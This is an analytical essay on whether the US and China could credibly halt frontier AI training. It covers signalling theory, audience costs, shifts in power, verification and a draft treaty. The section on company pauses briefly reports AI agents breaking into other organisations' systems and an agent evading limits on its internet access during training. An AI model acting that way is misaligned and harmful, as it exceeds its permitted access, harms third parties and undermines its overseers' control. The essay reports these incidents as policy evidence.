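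Most real measures combine these types of cost. When the United States builds a nuclear base in an allied country, the construction is a sunk cost and the upkeep, which Quek roughly estimates at $260 million a year, is an instalment cost. Scrapping a cluster wastes money and also delays any later breach, because the state would have to rebuild. Idling the cluster loses income every month, but it is a weaker signal because the owner can switch the machines back on.

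A government can also incur reducible costs without making a deposit. One of Quek's examples is a government that builds bomb shelters. These are expensive now but would reduce its losses in a later war, which makes its threat to fight more believable. Similarly, a government could refit its training centres to run existing models for customers. It could earn back the expense during a long halt, but would waste much of it by returning to training quickly.

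In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either signal. They do better on average by tying their hands, even though this creates a greater risk of war. A state that has tied its hands to a halt faces a different danger, being stuck with its promise after its rival has resumed training. The penalty for breaking the promise should therefore lapse if the rival breaks the halt first, which requires someone to decide who broke it first.

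Reiter (2025) argues in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* that states avoid tying their hands. Drawing mainly on the Cold War, he concludes that leaders prefer flexible commitments because they fear being dragged into the wrong war. Governments would probably also fear being bound to a halt they came to regret, and so insist on exit clauses. These clauses would make a halt easier to sign but less reassuring.

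### How people judge the signals

Quek tested the four signals on 1,707 American adults in December 2017. The participants read about Country X, which threatens war unless Country Z leaves a disputed territory. Each saw one type of signal with a cost of 0, 2 or 10, on a scale from costless to extremely costly, and then rated how likely X was to carry out its threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely). The table gives the average ratings.

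| Signal | No cost | Low cost | High cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Sunk costs | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Instalment costs | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible costs | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

Except with reducible costs, a low-cost signal did no better than a free one. It scored slightly lower each time, though those differences could be due to chance. Fearon had suggested that a half-hearted signal may reveal a lack of resolve. If people judge promises to halt training the same way, idling one old cluster would be no more convincing than a speech. Instalment costs were the least effective, since even the difference between the free and high-cost versions could be due to chance.

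Comparisons between the signals are not very reliable, though reducible costs look clearly the most believable. A threat that costs nothing should be equally believable in all four experiments, yet its average rating ranges from 3.11 to 4.45, so the wording probably affected the answers. When the cost was high, reducible costs and tied hands were rated almost the same. The experiments also tested threats rather than promises, and surveyed members of the public rather than officials. Quek cites a study in which an elite sample responded to costly signals much as the public did.

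### Proving restraint before gaining dominance

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, L. C. R. Patell and O. E. Guest use a game to study which signals would lead others to believe an American promise not to exploit a decisive advantage.

In the game, state A is either restrained or aggressive, and only A knows which. A chooses how large a signal to send. State B sees the signal and decides whether to attack. If B doesn't attack, A is certain to gain a decisive advantage and then chooses whether to exploit it.

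Each side loses *c* in a war. A gains *V* from exploiting its advantage if it is aggressive, and nothing if it is restrained. B loses more from being exploited than from fighting. If A leaves B alone, both get 0, apart from the cost of the signal.

Suppose *c* is 10 and *V* is 50, and B will attack unless A sends a signal. If the signal is a sunk cost, a restrained A will accept a cost of up to 10, the cost of the war it avoids. An aggressive A will accept up to 60, because it avoids the war and also gets the chance to gain 50. It will therefore copy any signal that a restrained A is willing to send, and B learns nothing. Instalment costs fail for the same reason, since A bears them whether or not it exploits B.

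Tying hands can succeed, but it doesn't reveal A's type. If A faces a penalty of at least 50 for exploiting B, even an aggressive A does better to leave B alone, so B doesn't need to know which type it faces. The penalty has to be at least *V*, regardless of the costs of war. Reducible costs have the same threshold. For example, A could deposit 50 and recover it only by leaving B alone.

Patell and Guest also found a special case in which these two signals do reveal A's type. An aggressive A might fear that B will catch up if left alone. If B catching up is at least as bad for A as a war, and the penalty for exploiting B is at least *V* + *c* (60 here), an aggressive A would rather fight now than send the signal. B can then trust any A that sends it, but war breaks out whenever A is aggressive.

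They identify two further problems. In the power shift problem, a penalty that seems huge today may be trivial to a country that AI has made far richer and stronger. In the type shift problem, A's leaders are replaced, or the prospect of dominance changes what they want. Suppose B would lose 100 by being exploited, and a restrained A has some chance of turning aggressive before it gains its advantage. B then holds back only if that chance is at most 10/100, or 10%.

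If the penalty is at least *V*, it deters an aggressive A as well, so a change in A's type does no harm by itself, although the appendix presents it as a way for the tied-hands solution to fail. The change does cause trouble if the new leaders value dominance at more than *V*, or if B was relying on A's good character rather than on a penalty.

Patell and Guest are more hopeful when B doubts that AI can provide a decisive advantage, that America will get one, or that America would use it. If B gave each a 40% chance, the chance of all three would be about 6%, and with the same numbers B wouldn't attack even without a signal.

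### What carries over to a halt

A state that secretly breaks a halt gains a decisive advantage only if its hidden training succeeds. An honest state may also differ from a cheat by fearing the race more, rather than by being less ambitious. This changes what observers can learn from sunk costs.

This example uses the version of the Roussel model in which a halted state can't win, with two equal states and a 15% risk of catastrophe if anyone races. State B will halt if State A sends a convincing signal, and otherwise both will race. The table shows the most that A would give up to send the signal, depending on what A plans to do once B has stopped.

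| State A | Value of winning | Loss from catastrophe | Most it would pay if it plans to halt | Most it would pay if it plans to race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frightened | 1 | 4 | 0.675 | 0.425 |
| Complacent | 1 | 1 | 0.225 | 0.425 |
| Ambitious | 3 | 4 | 0.825 | 1.275 |

A frightened A does best to halt and would accept a sunk cost of up to 0.675. A complacent A does best to cheat and would accept up to 0.425. A sunk cost of 0.5 therefore separates the two types, because only the frightened one would accept it. This can't happen in Patell and Guest's game, where war is equally bad for both types and the aggressive one has more to gain by avoiding it. Here the frightened type, which is the honest one, gains more from ending the race because it fears the race more.

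However, the ambitious A fears a catastrophe as much as the frightened A does but values winning three times as highly. It would accept a sunk cost of up to 1.275 and then cheat. Sunk costs can therefore show that a government isn't complacent about the danger, but not that it has given up on winning. The signal would also be very expensive, at half the value of winning the race.

Now suppose B has an even chance of catching a secret run early enough to rejoin the race on equal terms. The rewards for cheating fall by half, so both the complacent A and the ambitious A do better by halting, and the signal becomes unnecessary.

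A tied-hands penalty can also deter hidden training when it is smaller than the prize, if the training is more likely to fail than succeed. Suppose a secret run would bring A 50 if it succeeded and make A too strong to punish, but A would face the penalty if it were caught first. With an 80% chance of success, the penalty must be at least 200 to deter A. With a 50% chance it must be at least 50, and with a 20% chance only 12.5.

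The type shift problem applies to a halt in full, since Trump's successor might fear AI less or want to win more.

Instalment costs may be even less useful in a halt than in Patell and Guest's game, because a state that breaks out can stop bearing them and so bears less than an honest state. If inspectors cost 0.02 a month, a state that plans to break a two-year halt after eight months expects to bear 0.16, while an honest one expects to bear 0.48. Inspectors may still be well worth having for what they find.

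### Who would punish a broken promise?

A president's pledge constrains him only if somebody will punish him for breaking it. *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (Tomz 2007) provided the first direct evidence that voters do this, using experiments within public opinion surveys. Respondents thought less of a president who made a threat and then backed down than of one who stayed out of the dispute from the start.

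Tomz found that the penalty for backing down increased as the crisis escalated, but Trager and Vavreck point out that this was true only when a president backed down after fighting had begun. Tomz found no evidence that a president could raise the penalty with a display of force before the fighting. If promises work the same way, a president can't make a halt much more binding by announcing it more dramatically.

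Breaking a halt is more like joining a war after promising to stay out. In *Commitment and Consistency in Audience Costs Theory* (2015), Levy, McKoy and colleagues reasoned that voters who value consistency should punish this too, and found in a survey experiment that they did. Takei and Paolino repeated the study in 2023 and did not find the effect. It may depend on the time and context, which would make it hard for a rival to predict how voters will react several years into a halt.

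Foreign governments could also punish a state that cheated by refusing to trust it in future. Takei (2025), in *International Reputation Costs and Assurances*, studied this loss of trust in East Asia with a preregistered survey experiment. Patell and Guest cite it as evidence that audience costs can make assurances credible. Like Delaney, they doubt that such penalties would restrain a state with a decisive advantage. But during a halt, other countries could still punish a cheat until its secret training run succeeded.

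The historical evidence for audience costs is weaker. Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard argued in *The Cost of Empty Threats* (2011) that there is no evidence of them in any crisis since 1945. They found that leaders rarely make unambiguous threats, and that the public cares more about the policy and the country's honour than about whether a leader keeps his word. Marc Trachtenberg examined a dozen great-power crises and found little sign that audience costs were crucial in any of them. The lack of examples doesn't settle the matter, because leaders who expect a heavy penalty will avoid incurring it.

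A written promise to halt could be far clearer than most threats, which would remove one source of doubt. But if voters care mostly about the policy, a president could justify breaking the promise by saying that China was cheating or that one more training run would secure America's lead, and many might approve. In a 2019 survey experiment, Evers, Fisher and Schaaf found that presidents could reduce the penalty for backing down by saying it served the national interest. Patell and Guest likewise doubt that Americans would punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary if America seemed to benefit.

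China has no competitive national elections, but its leaders can still face audience costs. The political scientist Jessica Chen Weiss found that the government has sometimes allowed nationalist protests and sometimes suppressed them. Allowing protests shows resolve, because the crowds might turn against the government if it backs down. But nationalist crowds would be more likely to punish Beijing for halting training than for resuming it. To tie its hands to a halt in this way, the government would have to let people campaign against frontier AI and fear a backlash from them if it resumed training.

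*Domestic Institutions and Credible Signals* explains differences in audience costs by whether an alternative ruler is available and how hard it is to mobilise against the current one. By this measure, some autocracies can create larger audience costs than others. A leader with no obvious replacement would risk little punishment at home for breaking a promise to halt training.

However severely American voters would punish a broken promise, the penalty reassures Beijing only if Chinese officials expect it. *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary* (Takei, Moon and Imada, 2026) examines such penalties from the opponent's side.

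### Laws and deposits

A law would bind a president more firmly than a speech. Congress would have to vote to repeal it, probably after a public debate, so a rival would have some warning. Patell and Guest favour stronger congressional control over the use of force for similar reasons.

But a law that bound only companies would not cover the government's own secret projects. Patell and Guest note that the Defense Secretary can waive normal reporting for some classified programmes, so that only a few people on the relevant congressional committees learn about them. They propose ending such waivers for weapons developed with AI. A law on halting could also end them for training runs, which would matter because a secret military run is the breach Beijing would have most reason to fear. Patell and Guest warn that such rules might backfire by suggesting that new AI weapons are close.

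Patell and Guest discuss escrow as a reducible cost that could be scaled up as far as necessary, though they consider it highly speculative. If the depositor gets its assets back on a fixed date, it can break its promise the next day. They suggest that America deposit computer chips in a country over which it has little control. America could keep using the chips remotely, so they could stay there indefinitely, and the host could seize or destroy them if America broke its promise.

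A deposit held abroad might suit a halt even better than the problem it was proposed for. A state can't use chips held abroad for a secret run at home, though the host would have to make sure nobody used them remotely for frontier training. A state caught partway through a secret run probably couldn't take its deposit back by force, as an aggressive state with a decisive advantage might.

The size of the deposit is harder to settle, because it depends on how likely a secret run is to succeed, and the two governments would probably disagree about that. The agreement would also have to return A's chips if B broke the halt first, because in Patell and Guest's model, A loses its deposit if B attacks, even though A has done nothing wrong.

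They also consider automatic penalties, such as a switch that cuts power to important military data centres if America strikes first. A switch triggered by forbidden training would spare other governments having to decide whether to punish a powerful state. It would also give a rival a reason to fake evidence of such training, and a heavier penalty would make a false alarm more damaging.

### What company pauses reveal

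Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, once pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped the pledge when it rewrote its safety policy in February 2026. Under the new policy, it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

The pledge tied Anthropic's hands only through its reputation, and the company could change the policy without anyone else's consent. Anthropic may have been sincere when it made the pledge, but a rival government would still notice that the pledge gave way under competition, which is when a promise to halt would matter most.

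Later that year, several companies went beyond statements and paused training. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August after its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It held back its largest planned run until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra*. In September it announced a broader pause after an agent in a training run had evaded limits on its internet access, the Press Trust of India reported. Anthropic, whose models had breached three organisations during security tests, paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, according to its August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

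These pauses presumably delayed both companies and cost them money. But a company determined to win the race also has good reason to stop when its agents are breaking into other people's computers. Suppose a Chinese analyst thinks there is a 30% chance that Washington would keep a joint halt. If OpenAI would pause after such an incident 95% of the time when Washington would keep the halt and 90% of the time when it wouldn't, the pause should raise the analyst's estimate only to about 31%.

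The analyst might not separate the company from the government so clearly. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, a private developer, as an extension of American state power. An analyst with that view could mistake a company's pause for official policy and overestimate Washington's willingness to halt. Or he might suspect a trick, especially since Trump was ruling out "brakes" around the time of OpenAI's September pause.

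The pauses are some evidence that a leading developer can stop important training at short notice when it wants to, but not that it would stay stopped once it felt safe. OpenAI said it would resume when it was confident in its additional safeguards. A halt could require it to wait long after that, while a competitor it couldn't monitor promised to do the same.

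## What happens when power and stakes shift during a halt?

A government that signals convincingly on the day it halts must still keep its promise for years, while both countries' chips, methods and leaders change. If one side expects to be much weaker by the end of the halt, it faces the commitment problem Fearon described and may prefer to race immediately.

### Conflict without secrets

*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) showed that a large, fast shift in power can cause a war even between states that know everything about each other. In its model, two states divide a new unit of benefits in every period. Either can fight instead, which locks in its expected share of all future units but destroys some of their value. Because neither can bind itself to a future division, a rising state can compensate a declining one only with what it hands over now and what it will still have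 reason to concede later.

Suppose each unit is worth 1 when it arrives, and the states value each period at 90% of the one before. All the units together are then worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. A declining state that would win half of this by fighting now, with a one-off loss of 0.1, expects 5 − 0.1 = 4.9. If it doesn't fight, it can get at most all of today's unit and a share *s* of every later one, worth 1 + 9*s* in total. It fights if 1 + 9*s* is less than 4.9, that is, if *s* is below about 0.43.

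The declining state's later share depends on its later power. With these numbers, its share falls below 0.43 once its chance of winning drops from 50% to about 42%, so a fairly small shift is enough to make it fight. But losses from conflict are very small in this example. Powell assumes that fighting destroys a fraction of every later unit. If that fraction is a tenth, the threshold is 0.39, and the state would fight only once its chance of winning dropped to about 32%.

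The speed of a shift in power matters as well as its size. With the one-off cost, suppose the declining state's chance of winning will fall from 50% to 20%. If it falls in one period, the state expects at most 2.89 from peace, so it fights. If it falls by five percentage points a period, the rising state can keep the peace by taking only 4% of the first unit, 9% of the second and so on, up to 29% of the sixth.

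Powell's general condition compares the shift with what the states save by not fighting. Let *M* be what the rising state can secure by fighting now, *M*′ what it will be able to secure next period, *N* what the declining state can secure now, and *T* the total to be divided. With a discount factor δ (0.9 here), conflict follows when

δ*M*′ − *M* > *T* − (*M* + *N*).

In the example the right-hand side is 10 − 9.8, or 0.2.

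### Two fears about the same halt

In a halt, the equivalent of fighting is resuming the race, perhaps with some sabotage. The leader fears that the follower will use the halt to catch up, while the follower fears that the leader, which still has its data centres, will restart without warning and get too far ahead to catch before anyone can respond.

Suppose the leader would win 70% of the time by racing now, and the other numbers stay the same. The leader races unless its later share will be at least 66%, and the follower races unless its own will be at least 21%. The halt therefore lasts only if the leader's later share is between 66% and 79%. The obvious remedies for the two fears also conflict, because dismantling some of the leader's data centres would reassure the follower but also help it catch up.

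The range is much wider if racing is dangerous. If a race lowers each state's payoff by 2 instead of 0.1, the halt survives as long as the leader's later share is at least 44%. Even a leader that expected to lose its entire lead could then prefer the halt. This is the best argument that a shift in power need not end a halt, but it only works if the leader believes racing is dangerous.

Restarting first may also bring an advantage. Powell treats a first-strike advantage as a hidden shift in power, because a state that keeps talking gives its rival the chance to strike. Suppose two evenly matched states would each win 56% of the time if they restarted first and 44% if they restarted second, and that conflict destroys a tenth of the benefits. Each expects 0.56 × 0.9 = 0.504 of the total from restarting first. No division can give both states that much, so a sufficiently patient state will restart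 rather than keep talking.

### How much power would AI shift?

Powell's argument requires some way to lock in an advantage. A race to a decisive AI system would provide one, but a race to a somewhat better product might not.

Fearon's chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues gives a reason to expect a smaller shift, at least between nuclear powers. He compares conflict before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side tends to win. Conflict between nuclear powers is closer to an auction in risk, like Schelling's brinkmanship, which a weaker state can win if it cares more about the outcome. North Korea has a tiny economy, yet its weapons protect it from invasion by far richer countries. Fearon therefore expects that even enormous economic growth from AGI would give its owner only limited power to coerce the United States or China.

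Fearon doesn't discuss a halt, but in Powell's terms his argument implies that the losing side's later share can't fall very far. He does allow for smaller shifts. For instance, better targeting could help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan, and then it could matter who had the technology first. So a halt could be stable where national survival is concerned but still break down over Taiwan.

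Fearon is more worried that AGI would help individuals and small groups make biological or chemical weapons. That danger threatens both governments without shifting power between them, so it gives them a reason to halt that doesn't create a commitment problem. He thinks cooperation against it would be difficult because the same research has enormous peaceful uses.

The speed of the shift is also in dispute. In the same collection, Mueller assumes that AGI won't appear before the 2030s and will then take more than a few years to spread through economies and armed forces. Miles Brundage expects AI to be able to do most economically valuable computer-based work by 2027. In Powell's terms, a transition as slow as Mueller's leaves far more room for compensation than a fast one. In *An Economic Theory of War*, Monteiro and Debs (2018) describe large and rapid shifts in economic power as exceedingly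 rare, though a decisive AI system might be an exception.

### Bargaining over power itself

A rising state could also agree to stay weaker. *Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux 2011) added this option to the standard model and proved that, with complete information, war never occurs if states can freely trade the sources of their power. The size and speed of the coming shift make no difference. In the eighteenth century, for example, the French minister Choiseul kept his navy at two-thirds the size of Britain's to avoid provoking a preventive attack.

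A halt is a bargain of this kind, since the two sides negotiate over the computing power and research that will make them strong later. But knowledge is hard to give up. Chadefaux replies that intangible strengths such as knowledge mostly matter in combination with material ones, so a state can offset them by giving up more equipment. If power depended equally on chips and methods, a country whose methods became twice as efficient could restore the balance by halving its chips. But its rival would have to know about the improvement, which the country would have a strong reason to hide.

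Chips also produce wealth, which makes them harder to give up. Chadefaux shows that bargaining can fail when the things that bring power are also valuable in themselves and the two states differ in how much they care about the future. The worst combination is a patient state in decline facing an impatient one on the rise. He suggests that autocracies may be more patient than democracies, which would make an American surge more dangerous than a Chinese recovery, but he warns that a state's patience is hard to observe.

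Some capabilities also can't be gained or given up in small steps. A state either has its first nuclear weapon or doesn't, and one more training run might similarly push a model past an important threshold. The rising state may then have to choose between a concession too small to reassure its rival and one so large that the rising state itself becomes the threatened side.

### When power shifts out of sight

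In *Known Unknowns* (2014), Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro combined hidden information with shifts in power that a state deliberately causes by investing in weapons. The threat of preventive war deters investments that a rival can see, so peace holds. If the rival can't see the investment, the state may try to present the new weapons as an accomplished fact. Knowing this, the rival may attack without conclusive evidence, as they argue the United States did in Iraq in 2003.

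The same could happen in a halt. If state A would lose 50 from a successful secret run by state B, and would lose 20 by ending the halt to forestall one, it should end the halt once it thinks B is more than 40% likely to be cheating, even though B may still be more likely to be honest than not. If A would lose only 10 by ending the halt, the threshold would fall to 20%. Debs and Monteiro likewise found that the more effective preventive wars are, the more likely states are to launch them against rivals that aren't arming. A government that keeps its data centres ready for a quick restart is better protected against a cheat but more likely to abandon an honest partner.

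Learning more about a rival may not make a settlement easier to reach. *Information, Commitment, and War* (2011), by Scott Wolford, Dan Reiter and Clifford Carrubba, models wars in which one side has private information and power is also shifting. Fighting normally reveals resolve and so brings a settlement closer. In this model it can instead prolong the war, because a state may learn that its opponent will become unacceptably strong.

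Powell sees something similar in the approach to the Second World War. After Germany annexed Austria in 1938, the senior British diplomat Alexander Cadogan thought that expansion to the east might follow but warned against rushing to conclusions. A few days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that he could see no way to accommodate Hitler if Hitler really wanted to annex land in the east. Britain fought once it had become more certain of Hitler's aims. Talks between Washington and Beijing could similarly end a halt if they convinced the Americans that China saw the halt mainly as a chance to catch up.

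### Three ways the stakes can change

The stakes can change even if the balance of power doesn't. The prize may grow as a decisive capability gets closer, an incident may make the danger look worse, or new leaders may have a different level of resolve. The table starts from the earlier case of two equal states, with a prize worth 1, a loss of 4 in a catastrophe and a 15% risk of catastrophe if either state races. A halted state can't win the prize if its rival races, so each government must be 63% sure that its rival will halt before it halts too.

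| Change | Confidence needed to halt | Time each side holds out over who halts first | Effect on earlier signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prize grows to 1.5 | 89% | Half as long again | Old assurances may be too weak |
| The perceived risk rises to 25% | 33% | About 40% shorter | Old assurances hold, and old threats to race lose force |
| A new leader takes over | Depends on the leader | Uncertain | Evidence of the old leader's intentions expires |

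Each state keeps half the prize in a joint halt but gets 85% of it by racing alone, so a bigger prize raises the value of cheating more than the value of halting. Once the prize exceeds about 1.7, a government with these fears won't halt, however much it trusts its rival.

A larger prize also weakens signals that worked before. Suppose A had shown, through an expensive gesture, that it would count a catastrophe as a loss of at least 2.5. That was enough when the prize was 1, because the loss had to be at least about 2.3 for A to prefer halting. With a prize of 1.5, the loss has to be at least 3.5, which the old gesture doesn't show. A penalty for cheating that matched the original prize would also be too small, unless the two sides had agreed to raise it as AI improved.

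Greater perceived danger has the opposite effect. A state that would have halted at a 15% risk will certainly want to at 25%, so its rival can still rely on its earlier assurances. New signals become less informative, since even fairly complacent governments would stop after a bad enough accident. The figure for holding out assumes that the risk of disaster is the only drawback of waiting and that both governments revise their estimates. If only A becomes more afraid, B has a reason to wait for A to halt first.

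When a rival changes leaders, much of what a government has learned about the rival's resolve no longer applies. In the earlier war of attrition, prizes were spread evenly between 0 and 1, so if a rival had held out longer than half of the possible opponents would have, its expected prize was 0.75. A new leader's prize could be anywhere on the scale, which returns the expected value to 0.5. A government that expects an election in the rival country may therefore hold out for a less determined leader, even if it would otherwise have given way.

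### Does agreement need a crisis?

In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper from the think tank Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue that rapid progress towards global rules on AI may be possible only when the consequences of inaction become too serious to ignore. They discuss AI governance in general, not a halt. They think a crisis could weaken vetoes and force quick decisions, but only for a short time.

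One analysis compares three crises. The financial crisis of 2007–08 led to new banking rules and a new oversight body, the Financial Stability Board. In 2017, the WannaCry ransomware attack infected more than 200,000 computers in a day and prompted reforms in Britain, but few international ones. COVID-19 killed more than seven million people by the official count and still produced few lasting arrangements for dealing with similar threats. According to the analysis, the financial response succeeded because the harm fell on all the major economies, the causes were fairly clear, and existing institutions had the capacity and authority to act.

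These three cases are reasonable evidence that a crisis alone isn't enough for agreement, but they can't show that agreement requires a crisis, because all three are crises. One of the paper's examples suggests that it doesn't. In 2016, governments agreed to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, a group of refrigerant gases, using an American-led draft that had been ready for years. The paper attributes the agreement to political alignment and mentions no disaster that prompted it.

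The AI incidents of 2026 have been too limited to test the claim properly. Bessent and Trump refused to slow down that September, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. But the direct victim of the break-in was one company, far from the shared harm Wilkinson and colleagues have in mind.

A crisis could also produce a halt that doesn't last. In the example above, two governments that are each 50% confident that the other will halt would stop training when they put the risk at 25%, because they would then need only 33% confidence. If the alarm faded and their estimate fell back to 15%, they would again need 63%, and both would resume. To make the halt last, governments would have to use the short period of alarm to set up penalties and inspections that still work after it passes.

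Wilkinson and colleagues recommend drafting agreements in advance, settling the main obligations and leaving other parts for governments to adapt to the crisis. Drafting a halt agreement early has another advantage: neither side knows yet whose laboratories an accident will damage, so neither can shape the terms to exploit the other's weakness. A treaty drafted by outsiders offers less of this benefit, because governments would still have to negotiate its terms during the crisis.

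### Halts in renewable stages

Two governments could halt training for a few months at a time and renew the agreement if both had complied. Each would risk less at the start, and a new leader could withdraw openly at the next renewal instead of cheating. The United States and China already have a trade truce with an expiry date.

Short stages don't slow the shift in power by themselves, but the two sides can use each renewal to correct it, for instance by lowering the chip limit of a country whose methods have improved. Short stages also let each side give up its capabilities gradually. Powell describes an earlier result of Fearon's in which states bargaining over a source of power never fight, as long as each concession changes the balance only slightly. In Powell's version, where fighting destroys a tenth of the benefits, conflict is certain only if a single concession shifts the odds by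 at least 11 points. Closing data centres a few at a time could keep each shift below that threshold, but sharing a secret training method might not.

Stages are less useful for finding out whom to trust. If cheating would gain little in the first stage and a lot later, a patient cheat will comply at first. A government that began 50% sure its rival was trustworthy would still be 50% sure after the rival complied fully in the first stage. If the first stage were tempting enough that half of all cheats would cheat during it, compliance would raise that confidence to 67%, above the 63% needed in the earlier example. But the government would have to take a real risk of being cheated to learn this.

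Every renewal is also a new chance to demand better terms. A two-year halt in three-month stages needs seven renewals. If each had a 5% chance of failing, the halt would have about a 30% chance of ending early. Automatic renewal would reduce this danger, because to end the halt a government would have to announce that it was leaving, not just fail to agree. Leaving the end date open would also help, since both sides would prepare to race as a fixed date approached.

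Even then, each side would want to stay ready in case the other didn't renew. Powell points out that states may prefer a war to paying for deterrence indefinitely. In the first example, an even split of the benefits is worth 5 to each state, slightly more than the 4.9 from fighting. If keeping idle data centres ready costs 0.05 a period, or 0.5 in total over time, the value of the halt falls to 4.5. Each state would then rather race now, although both would be better off if neither had to stay ready.

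## How much credibility can verification add?

If both governments keep idle data centres ready for a quick restart, each will want proof that the other's are idle. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher, 2024) defines verification as the processes or tools that make one party more confident that another is following the agreed rules, usually by detecting violations. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of that study, governments would benefit from knowing where AI chips are, how their owners use them and what the resulting AI systems can do.

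Verification does not reveal a government's resolve, because a government that fears losing control of AI may have exactly the same chips idle as one that is waiting for a chance to cheat.

Verification can still make resolve matter less. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) argues that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is constrained too, and that shared warning signs and enforceable brakes could work without trust. In the version of the race model where a halted state can't win, a government with a *C* (its cost of losing control) of 4 had to be 63% sure that its rival would halt, and one with a *C* of 1 wouldn't halt at all. To give an idea of how much verification could change this, the table adds inspectors who may catch a secret run early enough for the other side to rejoin the race on equal terms.

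| Chance of catching a secret run in time | Confidence needed if *C* is 4 | Confidence needed if *C* is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | Won't halt |
| 50% | 31% | 94% |
| 80% | 13% | 38% |
| 90% | 6% | 19% |

Good inspections could therefore persuade even a government that barely fears the race to join, and neither side would have to learn the other's *C*. But both sides have to trust the inspectors, because a government that thinks its rival has found a way around them will use the top row.

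### Catching a cheat in time

Suppose a state would gain 10 from an undetected secret run and lose 5 if inspectors caught it, both compared with keeping the halt. If the chance of detection is *d*, the state expects to gain by cheating when 10(1 − *d*) is greater than 5*d*, so deterring it requires a chance of detection above two in three. If the loss were 20, a chance just over one in three would be enough. If the gain were 100 and the loss still 5, the chance would have to be above 95%. When cheating could bring a decisive advantage, deterrence therefore requires either near-perfect inspections or a very heavy penalty.

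A state also has to detect a rival's breach and respond to it within the breakout time, which is how long the rival needs, after it starts to break the halt, to gain a decisive or dangerous capability. Suppose inspectors have a 15% chance each month of finding a secret training run, and a response takes three months. If breakout takes eight months, inspectors have to find the run in the first five, and the chance that they do is 56%. For that chance to exceed two in three, breakout would have to take at least ten months.

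Responding to a violation could easily take longer than detecting it. Officials would have to agree on what the inspectors had found, confront the other government and perhaps restart their own training. Washington and Beijing have few formal arrangements for this. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reports that their planned channel for AI incidents wasn't yet operating in mid-November and that officials were still relying largely on direct contact between senior people.

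False alarms could also end the halt. Suppose monitoring raises an alarm in 90% of years when B cheats and in 5% of years when it doesn't. If A thought B was 10% likely to cheat, an alarm would raise its estimate to 67%. In the earlier example, A did best to end the halt once it thought B was more than 40% likely to be cheating. A would therefore end the halt after an alarm, even though one alarm in three would be false. A quick inspection of the suspect site could save the halt, provided B let the inspectors in.

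### Using breakout time to set the limit

Governments could also use breakout time to decide what a halt should allow. They would permit only models and numbers of chips that would still leave a skilled team, say, two years from building something dangerous, rather than try to identify the first dangerous model. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran took this approach, aiming to keep Iran at least a year away from a bomb.

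With AI, the estimate would be much rougher. AI models help researchers build better ones, so progress may speed up toward the end, whereas half a bomb's worth of enriched uranium doesn't help anyone enrich the other half. A government that needs one year of warning might sensibly aim for two or three. It could trade the two limits against each other, for instance by keeping a stronger model and fewer chips. It could also delete its strongest models, though it couldn't delete those that developers have already published.

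### The MIRI agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from MIRI's governance team, sets out a detailed plan for verifying a halt. The United States and China would lead a coalition and try to draw in or restrain everyone else. The treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations in total, and would require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Smaller runs would be unrestricted. The limit is low enough to rule out training another model on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025 that took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. People could still use existing models.

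To enforce these limits, coalition governments would locate existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory and monitor how owners use them. Nobody could keep chips equivalent to more than 16 of Nvidia's H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside monitored facilities. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access, mainly to tell whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. Tamper-resistant devices on the chips might later replace some inspections.

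Hidden chips are the harder problem. The draft treaty would not rely on voluntary declarations, because each country would assume that the other was hiding chips. It would combine company records, spying, measurements of power use, whistleblowers and challenge inspections, in which one side demands access to a site it suspects. It would also let American and Chinese intelligence agencies check compliance independently, so neither government would have to trust an international body's findings.

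The agreement also restricts research, because better methods make the limits on chips obsolete. The drafters cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. An H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second in practice, so 16 of them would need about two years to reach the treaty's upper limit and about eight years to match DeepSeek-R1's training run. After one year of progress in methods, they could reach the same ability as DeepSeek-R1 in under three years, and after two years of progress, in under one. To keep breakout time constant, governments would have to cut the permitted number of unmonitored chips from 16 to about five after a year and to about two a year later. They would soon have to monitor home computers, which the drafters consider undesirable and perhaps impossible.

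Progress can also come in jumps. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the required operations by a factor of 7.2 on its own, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. A rival that made such a discovery in secret would give little warning.

Inspectors can't see a researcher's ideas, but the drafters think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute. Governments would interview them, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence. Inspectors would also check that permitted training runs used only approved methods, since an unfamiliar method would be evidence of forbidden research. This check only works on runs that a state declares.

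The drafters accept a shorter breakout time than they could have proposed. If governments scrapped the existing chips and the factories that make them, a cheater might need a decade or more to rebuild, but this would cost far more and be harder to agree on. In November 2025, the drafters believed their plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it then, but they warned that progress could undermine it. If methods have since improved at the usual rate, 16 chips can now do what 48 could then.

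The National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, rejects counting and capping AI as if it were a class of weapons, because AI is a general-purpose capability. The objection is weaker against a cap on chips, which are physical objects that a few companies make, than against a ban on research, where there is nothing to count.

### What inspectors could do now

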